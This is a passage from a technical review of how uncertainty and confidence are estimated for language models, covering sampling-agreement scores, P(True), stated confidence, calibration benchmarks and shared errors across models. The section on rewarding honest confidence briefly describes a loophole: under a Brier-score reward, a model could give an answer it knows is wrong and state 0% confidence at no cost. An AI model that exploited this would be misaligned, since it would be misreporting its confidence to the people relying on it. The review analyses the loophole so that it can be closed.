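A second test rated individual answers. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, the degree score's AUROC was 0.87 when all 20 answers to a question shared one uncertainty score, and 0.95 when each had its own confidence score. This supports Lin and colleagues' argument for distinguishing uncertainty from confidence. For GPT-3.5, the AUROC was about 0.81 either way. Scoring answers separately helps only if a model gives both right and wrong answers to the same question, and GPT-3.5 probably did so less often.

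The three graph scores performed similarly, and the choice of similarity measure made more difference. For LLaMA on Natural Questions, the degree score reached 41.1 with entailment, 40.2 with word overlap and 37.3 with non-contradiction. Word overlap is a reasonable choice for answers this short because it needs no NLI model, but its weakness with paraphrases would matter more for full sentences.

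The method can also work with fewer than 20 samples. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, the degree score reached 79.9 with three samples and 84.3 with ten. Sampling took most of the time. On a machine with eight graphics processors, generating 20 answers took 2 to 11 seconds per question, while the NLI model's 380 comparisons took about 0.8 seconds.

### Where token probabilities did better

Semantic entropy beat the degree score for LLaMA 2 on TriviaQA, 94.0 to 93.1. The sampling settings may partly explain this. Lin and colleagues used each model's default temperature, which was 0.6 for LLaMA 2 and 1 for the others. Answers vary less at a lower temperature, but token probabilities can still show that the model gave substantial weight to an alternative that never appeared in the sample.

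An additional experiment at temperature 0.5 fits this explanation. With three samples from LLaMA on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 92.2 and the degree score 87.3. With 20 samples, they were nearly equal, at 93.0 and 92.4. Temperature can't explain all the results, though, because the degree score narrowly beat semantic entropy for LLaMA 2 on both other datasets at the default settings.

The lower temperature also raised LLaMA's average accuracy on TriviaQA from 61% to 74%. Lowering the temperature therefore produces better answers but requires more samples to identify the bad ones.

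### The limits Lin and colleagues named

At temperature 0, where repeated sampling reveals nothing, Lin and colleagues suggest falling back on token probabilities or outside information.

They also warn that their scores, like semantic entropy, may miss factual errors that a model learned from its training data. The scores assume that agreement between a model's answers is a sign that they are right. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the consistency hypothesis in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. They turned it into three mathematical statements with statistical tests, and used one to design new scores that can outperform similar methods. The assumption is therefore useful on average, but it may not hold for a particular answer.

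All the experiments used question answering. Lin and colleagues thought their methods could also apply to open-ended tasks, but testing the scores there might require a lot of human evaluation, and it isn't clear what uncertainty means when a request has many good responses. If a model writes 20 different poems for the same request, the eigenvalue score may approach 20 even if all the poems are good.

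### What later black-box methods changed

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, review the methods that followed. Many keep the 2023 recipe of sampling and pairwise comparison but replace the final formula. Semantic nearest neighbour entropy, for example, applies a logarithm to each answer's total similarity:

U_SNNE(x) = −(1/m) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(wᵢⱼ / h),

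where the constant h controls how much more a close match counts than a distant one. With h = 1, the three-answer example scores −1.76. Three identical answers would score −2.10 and three unrelated ones −1.55, so a higher number still means more uncertainty.

Kernel language entropy returns to entropy but doesn't sort answers into strict groups. It builds a matrix from the similarities between answers, in which influence spreads between related answers much as heat spreads through connected objects. It then applies the entropy formula to the matrix's eigenvalues. For the BSkyB question, two-way grouping treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as no closer than "1998" and "2003", but a kernel can assign less uncertainty to the first pair.

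Other methods change the question. SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification) rewords the prompt and checks whether the answer stays the same. Its confidence in the original answer is the average similarity between that answer and the new ones, with more weight on rewordings that stay close to the original question. If four rewordings have weights of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the first three produce the same answer while the last produces a completely different one, the confidence is 2.6 / 3.2 = 0.81. SPUQ normally varies the temperature as well, but rewording alone could give some signal even at temperature 0. A careless paraphrase may ask for something else, which makes the test less reliable.

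Hybrid methods combine agreement with another kind of evidence. BSDetector gives 70% of the weight to agreement between samples and 30% to the model's verdict on its own answer. Wang and Zhang describe another proposal, which compares the answer with a second model's, on the grounds that measuring agreement within one model may have little room left to improve. Even a weaker second model provided useful information. The comparison could catch some errors that the first model makes consistently, as long as the second model hasn't learned the same ones.

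Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, train a small language model to predict an LLM's accuracy from a question and the LLM's answer, which avoids repeated sampling when the system is in use. Their method, APRICOT, first collects the LLM's answers to questions with known answers and clusters the questions by topic. The training target for each question is the LLM's accuracy on its cluster, so if the LLM is right on 40% of the questions in a cluster, the target for each of them is 0.4. They trained the small model on 12,000 TriviaQA questions and a similar number from CoQA, using answers from GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna, and report competitive calibration errors.

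Because it learns from labelled answers, APRICOT can assign low confidence to a topic on which the LLM is consistently wrong, which an agreement score can't do. But a developer has to collect labelled questions for each LLM, and may need to start again when the questions or the model change.

The 2023 scores still compare well with newer methods, at least on small models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* compared 16 methods on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the degree and eigenvalue scores ranked highest overall when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. Both reached an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA. Eccentricity had an AUROC of only 0.26 in the same test. Reversing its ranking would give 0.74, so the experiment may have used the score with the wrong sign.

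On the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the degree score's AUROC was only 0.57 on TriviaQA. It was 0.68 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.41 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, with a margin of error of 0.05 on the latter. BSDetector did considerably better on GSM8K, with 0.81, but only slightly better on TriviaQA, with 0.58. The drop on TriviaQA resembles the one between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 in 2023. For programs, an NLI model trained on ordinary sentences may also be unreliable for checking whether two answers are equivalent.

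Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two Qwen3 models, using five samples for each method that required repeated sampling. No method was best under every condition, but hybrids did well under most. A developer who has only a model's text could reasonably start with the degree score, which takes a few lines of code once the similarities are available, and then check on labelled questions whether adding a second signal improves it.

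## Asking the model how sure it is, and testing the answers as probabilities

A developer can also ask the model about its own answer. The developer can show the model the answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as a score, called P(True). Both semantic entropy and the degree score beat P(True) in the experiments above. Alternatively, the developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase and use that as the score. Stated confidence works with black-box access, while P(True) needs token probabilities. In their basic forms, both methods need one short extra question instead of ten or twenty extra answers.

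### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested P(True) on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The prompt contains the question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, with the rest on other tokens, the rescaled score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

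The idea grew out of multiple-choice tests, where the largest model's probabilities were well calibrated as long as the prompt listed lettered options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped because the model chose that option too rarely. Comparing several options seems to be easier than judging whether any of them is right. In the true-or-false format, the model judges one answer at a time, and the 52-billion-parameter model did this well when people had written the answers.

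The model did worse when judging its own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability it assigned to an answer being correct, was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed close to 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie near its boundary between right and wrong, which would make them hard to classify. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately, which supports this explanation.

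Adding 20 worked examples mainly improved calibration. Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them improved the scores on short questions, but had less effect on programs and maths solutions. The samples show which answers recur, so they add the agreement signal from the previous sections, but generating them takes extra computation, as it did there.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained the model to produce a score from the question alone, called P(IK), short for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each training question and taught the model to predict the share that were correct. Trained only on trivia, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.62 on school maths problems. Adding arithmetic, programming and passage completion to the training raised the maths figure to 0.75, even though the training still included no school maths problems. Like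 APRICOT, the method depends on training questions that resemble the ones it will be used on.

### Asking for a number or a phrase

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained language models to express their confidence in words on arithmetic problems, an experiment that Kadavath and colleagues describe as similar to their own. Most later studies asked for confidence in the prompt, without the training. For instance, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

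Early findings appear to conflict. A review, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), credits Tian and colleagues (2023) with showing that stated confidence often has a lower calibration error than token probabilities, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) with showing that it depends on the wording of the prompt. But *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) found that stated confidence varied little across 24 prompts. It also found that token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC 19% higher for Llama 2. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, 2024) also found that models' probabilities matched correctness more closely than their stated confidence, which was too high.

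The results on calibration error and AUROC are compatible, because a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. The disagreement about prompts is harder to resolve, because whether a score is "robust" depends on which prompts the researchers compared and how large a change they were willing to ignore.

Training on human feedback complicated matters further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for the kind of response that people prefer. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 found that this made the model's calibration worse than that of its base version, a result that Matta and colleagues credit with establishing calibration as the standard test. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2022 and gave a likely reason: training for reward concentrates probability on whatever earns the most. They largely repaired the calibration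 on three evaluations by raising the temperature to 2.5. At that setting, a P(True) of 0.95 becomes

0.95^0.4 / (0.95^0.4 + 0.05^0.4) = 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.30) = 0.76.

With two options, this adjustment never changes the order of the scores, so it can fix calibration but not discrimination. It also requires token probabilities. Someone who has only the words "95% sure" would need a set of labelled answers to find out how often answers with that stated confidence are correct.

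### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known figures for recent models come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected from almost 1,000 experts. As *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains, each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The benchmark uses the root-mean-square calibration error,

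RMSCE = √( Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))² ),

which squares the gaps before averaging them and so gives more weight to large ones. In the five-answer example from the first section, with two bins, it is 0.18 where the expected calibration error was 0.08.

According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, models typically had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80% when the benchmark came out. The table shows five models from 2026 on the same leaderboard. The last column is 100 minus each model's accuracy, which is roughly the calibration error the model would have if it always claimed to be 100% sure.

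| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |

Gemini's stated confidence was hardly better calibrated than if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. The top two entries on the leaderboard did better. The leader had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%, and the runner-up had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%. In August 2025, the leader on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50%. Since then, the top accuracy has more than doubled, while the leader's calibration error has fallen by about a fifth.

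These errors are partly due to how the benchmark's makers chose the questions. They included a short-answer question only if several leading models got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If a benchmark keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong, the model will show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on that benchmark. This effect should be weaker for newer models, which weren't used to select the questions, so some of the improvement since 2025 may not come from better self-assessment.

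Faulty questions also add to the calibration error. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, confirmed 668 of the questions, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. With the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45% to 36% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 40% to 32%. The other five models with reported figures improved by 7 to 10 points. On the questions whose wording or reference answer had changed, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63% to 28%, so many of its apparent confident errors there came from faults in the benchmark. When the researchers repaired a badly worded question, average stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points, depending on the model, so confidence also carried some information about the faults.

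The calibration error has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Kimi, with 24% accuracy and an error of 67%, was almost certainly overconfident, but GPT-5.4 Pro's figures could fit either. On a web-search benchmark, Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, found that the related model GPT-5.4 stated 25% confidence when it was right about 75% of the time. Kirgis suspects that the model overcorrected for the overconfidence of earlier models. A user who had learned from HLE to discount a model's stated confidence could therefore end up with a less accurate estimate on another task.

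### Rewarding honest confidence

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average of (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected score of

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875,

which is also the benchmark's baseline. Five of the 15 models scored worse than this. The human tester got 70.5% of the questions right and scored 0.105, which was among the three best results.

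The Brier score can also serve as a training signal. If an answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected penalty for stating c is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is smallest when c = p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the penalty averages 0.21 if the model states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. An ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on the stated number, so it doesn't train a model to state anything below 100%.

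Used alone, however, the penalty has a loophole. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% and pay nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same point about calibration error on HLE: a model that is always wrong with 0% confidence has an error of zero, while one that is always right with 0% confidence has an error of 100%. A developer can close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

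R = Y − (c − Y)².

When the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is. A deliberate error earns 0, while the answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average.

This argument applies only to the questions used in training. A model could earn a high reward by learning which kinds of training question it usually gets wrong, and still be badly calibrated on other questions, as P(IK) often was. A developer would therefore need to test the trained model on tasks that weren't in its training.

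### Perfect calibration with no information

The loophole is one case of a more general weakness in calibration. In the first section, a constant score of 0.6 gave five answers a calibration error of zero, and Matta and colleagues show that the trick works for any model. Let α be its accuracy on a set of questions, and let it state α every time. All its answers then fall into one bin, where the accuracy and the average confidence are both α, so

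RMSCE = √((α − α)²) = 0.

The AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer has the same confidence score as every wrong one. A reader can learn the model's average accuracy from the score, but not whether a particular answer is more likely to be right than another.

In their own experiments, for example, Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.000 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Its other figures imply that it got every question wrong and gave 0% confidence each time. Judged on calibration alone, it would rank above every other model they tested.

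Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of medical ones, and always states 70%. It is perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two, but 20 points too confident for someone who asks only about medicine. Matta and colleagues take this argument further by looking only at the wrong answers, where they find that the constant score is miscalibrated. That test seems unfair, because any score above 0% for a wrong answer fails it. Splitting the questions by topic is more useful, because a user knows the topic of a question before knowing whether the answer is right.

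### Do the numbers obey the rules of probability?

Matta and colleagues, who presented their audit at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that a confidence score should behave like a belief, and that beliefs should obey the rules of probability. The traditional justification is a betting argument. Someone who gives 90% to one answer and 80% to an incompatible one should be willing to pay $0.90 and $0.80 for two tickets, each worth $1 if its answer is right. At most one ticket can pay out, so the buyer is certain to lose at least $0.70.

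The audit applies these tests:

- **Rival answers.** The confidences in all the different answers to a question should sum to 1.
- **Product rule.** "In which country was the director of *Parasite* born?" has two steps, finding the director and finding the country. If confidence is 0.8 in the first step and 0.9 in the second once the director is known, it should be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in the whole.
- **Easier question.** A question that leaves out one of the steps should get no less confidence. Here, the country of birth of a named director should get at least 0.72.
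- **Rewording.** Confidence should stay the same when the question or the answer has different words but the same meaning.
- **Usefulness.** Confidence should be calibrated and should rank right answers above wrong ones.

The main experiment used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model answered each question 16 times at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers compared stated confidence, P(True) and an agreement score, which is the share of samples that give the same answer. Discrete semantic entropy uses this same share as the probability of a meaning. The researchers measured calibration, AUROC and the sums over rival answers on 1,500 SimpleQA questions, and tested the product rule on MuSiQue, a set of two-step questions.

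| Measure | Stated confidence | P(True) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Calibration error (RMSCE) | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average deviation from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |

The agreement score was far better at finding wrong answers, while stated confidence did little better than chance. Both stated confidence and P(True) were saturated, with nearly all their values at the extremes. If a model is almost always close to 100% sure, a calibration error of 0.778 means only about 22% of its answers are right.

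P(True) might have done better in another form. The audit used the basic version, without worked examples or a list of other samples, and Kadavath and colleagues had already found that version to be poorly calibrated.

### Why a saturated score passes

Stated confidence broke the product rule less than the other two scores, but only because a model that claims 100% for every question satisfies the rule automatically (1 × 1 = 1). Such a model also never gives an easier question less confidence, and rewording a question never changes its score. Matta and colleagues report that the saturated scores broke the easier-question rule in 4.9% of cases and moved by 0.025 on average when a question was reworded, compared with 31.0% and 0.163 for the agreement score.

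The test of rival answers does detect saturation. If the 16 samples contain six different answers and each gets about 100%, the confidences sum to about 6, which is 5 too high and close to the average in the table. The agreement score always passes this test because shares of a sample sum to 1, so passing is not evidence that the model is coherent.

The tests need to be used together because the constant score from the previous example can pass either one alone. At α = 0.6 it is perfectly calibrated but breaks the product rule, since 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36. Setting α to 1 satisfies the product rule, but the score is then badly calibrated unless the model is always right.

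### What a broken rule means

A violation may occur because the model's beliefs are incoherent or because the score measures them poorly. The agreement score could be a poor measure because it relies on the assumption that the share of samples giving an answer equals the model's belief in that answer. Most sampling methods rely on this assumption implicitly, and Matta and colleagues deserve credit for stating it.

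Sampling temperature can make the agreement score break the product rule even when the model's underlying probabilities obey it. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model's confidence is 0.8 for the first step, 0.9 for the second and 0.72 for the whole question, which is the product of the two. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each question has only two possible answers, each one token long. At the audit's temperature of 0.5, the agreement scores become 0.94, 0.99 and 0.87. The product of the first two is now 0.93, which is 0.06 higher than the score for the whole question.

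Matta and colleagues propose using the rewording tests to separate the two sources. If a score is stable under rewording and still breaks the rules, they attribute the violation to the model's beliefs. They go on to attribute the 31% to the model, but by their own criterion they can't, because the agreement score was not stable when they reworded the questions.

The easier-question test can count coherent answers as violations, because supplying the correct answer to the first step makes a question easier only for a model that would have got that step right. Suppose a model wrongly identifies a film's director as a famous Frenchman and answers "France" with a confidence of 0.86. The second question names the real director, whom the model has little information about, and the model's confidence falls to 0.4. The audit counts this as a violation, but a perfectly coherent person who had made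 the same mistake would react in the same way.

Random variation in the samples could also produce violations. If the leading answer has a true share of 60% in both versions of a question, two sets of 16 samples will give it a lower share in the easier version about 43% of the time. Matta and colleagues reply that more samples expose violations instead of removing them. They cite differences under rewording, which grew from 0.438 to 0.508 as the number of samples rose from 4 to 16, but that result comes from a different test. The 31% is therefore a rough indication that agreement scores can't be used as exact probabilities, and it doesn't measure how incoherent the model is.

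The follow-up experiments call for more caution. Five other models broke the easier-question rule at rates between 14% and 40%, but the margins of error imply that each rate comes from only about 14 to 40 questions. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with a version trained by RLHF, the RLHF version had a slightly better calibration error for the agreement score (0.325, down from 0.365) but a worse AUROC (0.498, down from 0.591). The figures for the original model are identical to the appendix's figures for Llama-3.3-70B, a later release, so the difference may not be due to RLHF alone.

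Prompting Llama-3-8B to reason step by step reduced its average deviation from the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144 but hardly changed its sensitivity to rewording. Training a model directly to obey the rules of probability is an obvious next step, which Matta and colleagues describe as unexplored.

Newer evidence suggests that incoherence can be useful as a warning. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability,

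P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

If there is an 80% chance that someone posted a letter today, a posted letter has a 90% chance of arriving tomorrow, and an unposted one can't arrive, the chance that the letter arrives tomorrow is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 72%. A model that gives the first three numbers and then states 90% for the arrival has contradicted itself. The most coherent model in the experiment did about 4.5 times better than the least coherent. Persistent contradictions were specific to certain items and unrelated to the length of the model's reasoning, but they were a sign of inaccurate estimates. A user who doesn't know the right answer could therefore ask for the component probabilities and the overall probability separately, and treat a mismatch as a reason to check the model's answer.

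## Confident errors: the objection that agreement is not truth

Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Its semantic entropy is 0, the degree score gives each answer the highest possible confidence, and the model can state 99% confidence without breaking any rule of probability. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) focus on this problem in *Position*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning whose slides use the Sydney example. They argue that mainstream UQ measures a model's consistency with itself and therefore can't detect mistakes that the model repeats.

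### The clustering argument

Clustering sorts items into groups by similarity, without labels for the right groups. An algorithm can find tight, well-separated groups that correspond to nothing of interest. Chen and colleagues argue that the main UQ methods are forms of clustering. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures how they are spread over the groups. The eigenvalue score estimates the number of groups from the graph Laplacian, as the standard technique of spectral clustering does.

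The description is accurate for these two methods. Both scores stay the same if we swap "Canberra" and "Sydney" throughout a set of answers, so both depend on the consistency hypothesis. We can't tell from the word "clustering" how often that hypothesis holds.

P(True) is harder to fit into the argument because it needs only one answer, so there is nothing to sort. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that P(True) instead divides the model's internal states into regions of high and low belief. Their evidence is a plot of hidden states from Qwen2.5-32B, where answers with high and low P(True) form separate clusters. But the model calculates P(True) from its hidden states, so states that lead to "True" ought to differ from states that lead to "False". A supervised classifier trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs would probably produce two clusters as well, so the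 clusters don't show that P(True) is unsupervised.

P(True) can also differ between "Canberra" and "Sydney". A model could write "Sydney" ten times and still give it a low P(True), because recognising a mistake may be easier than avoiding one. But like the sampling methods, P(True) comes from the same weights as the answer, so a false belief stored there can affect both the answer and P(True). The objection to relying on internal evidence therefore applies to P(True), even though the clustering description doesn't.

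### Different scores flag different questions

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the methods agree. They used Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of school science questions, and listed the questions each method rated most uncertain. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of each pair of lists, this time counting shared questions instead of shared words. The last row gives the average for two random lists.

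| Pair of methods | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and eigenvalue score | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Eigenvalue score and P(True) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Two random lists | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

If each top-10% list had 100 questions, semantic entropy and P(True) would share about 15, compared with 10 by chance. The two methods that overlap most would share about 37. The developer's choice of method therefore heavily affects which questions a system flags for checking.

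These figures seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' claim that the methods are philosophically identical. Semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score both measure agreement between samples, yet their lists overlap less than those of the eigenvalue score and P(True). The comparison doesn't show which list contained the most wrong answers. Low overlap could mean that the scores are mostly noise, or that they detect different errors and would work better together.

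### Wrong answers from models that know the right one

The argument matters only if confident errors are common. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for them on questions that a model can answer. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, plus Gemma 2 27B. They kept the questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy run and five runs at temperature 0.5.

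They then asked the same questions in two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students called Alice and Bob take a hard test that they only need to pass. When the model now answered wrongly, the researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy. They counted an error as certain if the model's certainty exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

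Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers from the Mistral models exceeded the threshold, and the other models gave similar results. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. In the child setting, about 20% of the base model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's wrong answers reached at least 0.9. The certain errors also overlapped between the two settings more than chance would explain, so they weren't just noise. When certainty was measured by token probability, the lists of certain errors from the two settings had a Jaccard similarity of 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of wrong answers.

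Chen and colleagues cite this work as evidence of confident hallucination, but it doesn't cover their Sydney example because Simhi and colleagues excluded questions that a model always gets wrong. The 10% to 40% figure is a share of the errors that the new settings caused, so it doesn't measure how many of a model's ordinary errors are confident. The Alice and Bob prompt may also lead the model to write what a mediocre student would say. Because the models had answered the plain questions correctly, a method that rewords the prompt, such as SPUQ, could expose many of these errors.

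### How often agreement is wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured repeated errors without that restriction. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 runs per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Agreement was the share of runs that gave the most common answer.

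Higher agreement went with more correct answers in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect relationship. Agreement was most misleading for the full-size GPT-4.1. On GPQA, it reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%. In a smaller test with ten runs on each of 48 questions, the error rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In both families, the largest model agreed with itself most but was not the most accurate.

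Some of this agreement was on an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of questions. A few GPQA questions also appear to have faulty answer keys. These error rates may not carry over to free-text answers, which have no option letters.

The obvious reply to Chen and colleagues is that agreement predicts correctness well above chance on many datasets. Semantic entropy's average AUROC in the *Nature* experiments was 0.79, for example. But a good average is compatible with a large blind spot. Suppose that a share h of the wrong answers score exactly like right answers, and that the method separates all the other errors perfectly. The first group contributes an AUROC of 0.5 and the second an AUROC of 1, so the total is

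AUROC = 0.5h + (1 − h) = 1 − h/2.

An AUROC of 0.79 then leaves room for h = 0.42. In this simplified case, the score could miss 42% of the errors completely.

Chen and colleagues make the same complaint about averages and propose a stricter test, which sets the threshold so that fewer than 0.1% of right answers trigger a warning and then counts the errors it catches. This seems to test the wrong thing, because such a threshold flags only the most uncertain answers, and confident errors would be the last to be flagged. Their other suggestion, calculating AUROC separately among answers with low uncertainty, fits the problem better.

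Another reply is that a score should measure what the model believes, and that a false belief is a fault in the model. Chen and colleagues accept that measuring belief is useful for research but say that users need to know whether an answer is right. Their argument is stronger for anyone deciding whether to rely on a response, and researchers already test their scores against correctness.

### Errors that several models share

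*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) extends the degree score to comparisons between models. It replaces the average dissimilarity among one model's answers with the average dissimilarity between that model's answers and those of several models. If a model always answers "Sydney" and half of the comparison answers are "Canberra", the original score is 0 but the new score is about 0.5.

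Two answers from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters predicted errors better than ten answers from one model. The average AUROC rose on all ten datasets, by up to 0.15. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70. Disagreement between models was also higher for wrong answers than for right ones among the 5% of cases where a model's answers were most consistent, which is where self-agreement is least useful. The method is less suited to tasks such as summarising, because good summaries can differ.

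The main weakness of checking one model against another is that models often make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that err independently would agree more than 33% of the time, but those tempting options can also mislead a second model used as a check.

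*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, an even higher figure. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. Weak models can outvote a strong one even when their errors differ, so the failed vote is weaker evidence of shared errors than the 87% figure.

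Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the problem. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces the largest part of the shared pattern in its data to a preference for certain answer letters. It also finds that two large models flagged the errors of Qwen2.5-7B better than 100 of that model's own samples did. But models also share errors on questions without answer letters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Unforeseeable events account for some of this correlation because they push every forecast off in the same direction, but they should affect human forecasters too.

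How much this objection matters depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 maths problems. In one of the six, all four gave an energy per mole where the reference answer was per gram.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the risk. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

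FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation ρ is 0.36. Both models then accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8% of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. The two values of ρ are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs from the same family and from different families, using one kind of probe on 15 open models. With that probe, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another probe, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Someone choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy before considering who made it.

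Measuring diversity directly may work better than inferring it from the developer's name. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for diversity and compared them with equally capable groups. The selected groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but left 5.5 more unanswered.

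### Learning from graded answers

A supervised predictor learns from answers that already carry a grade. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, describe the procedure:

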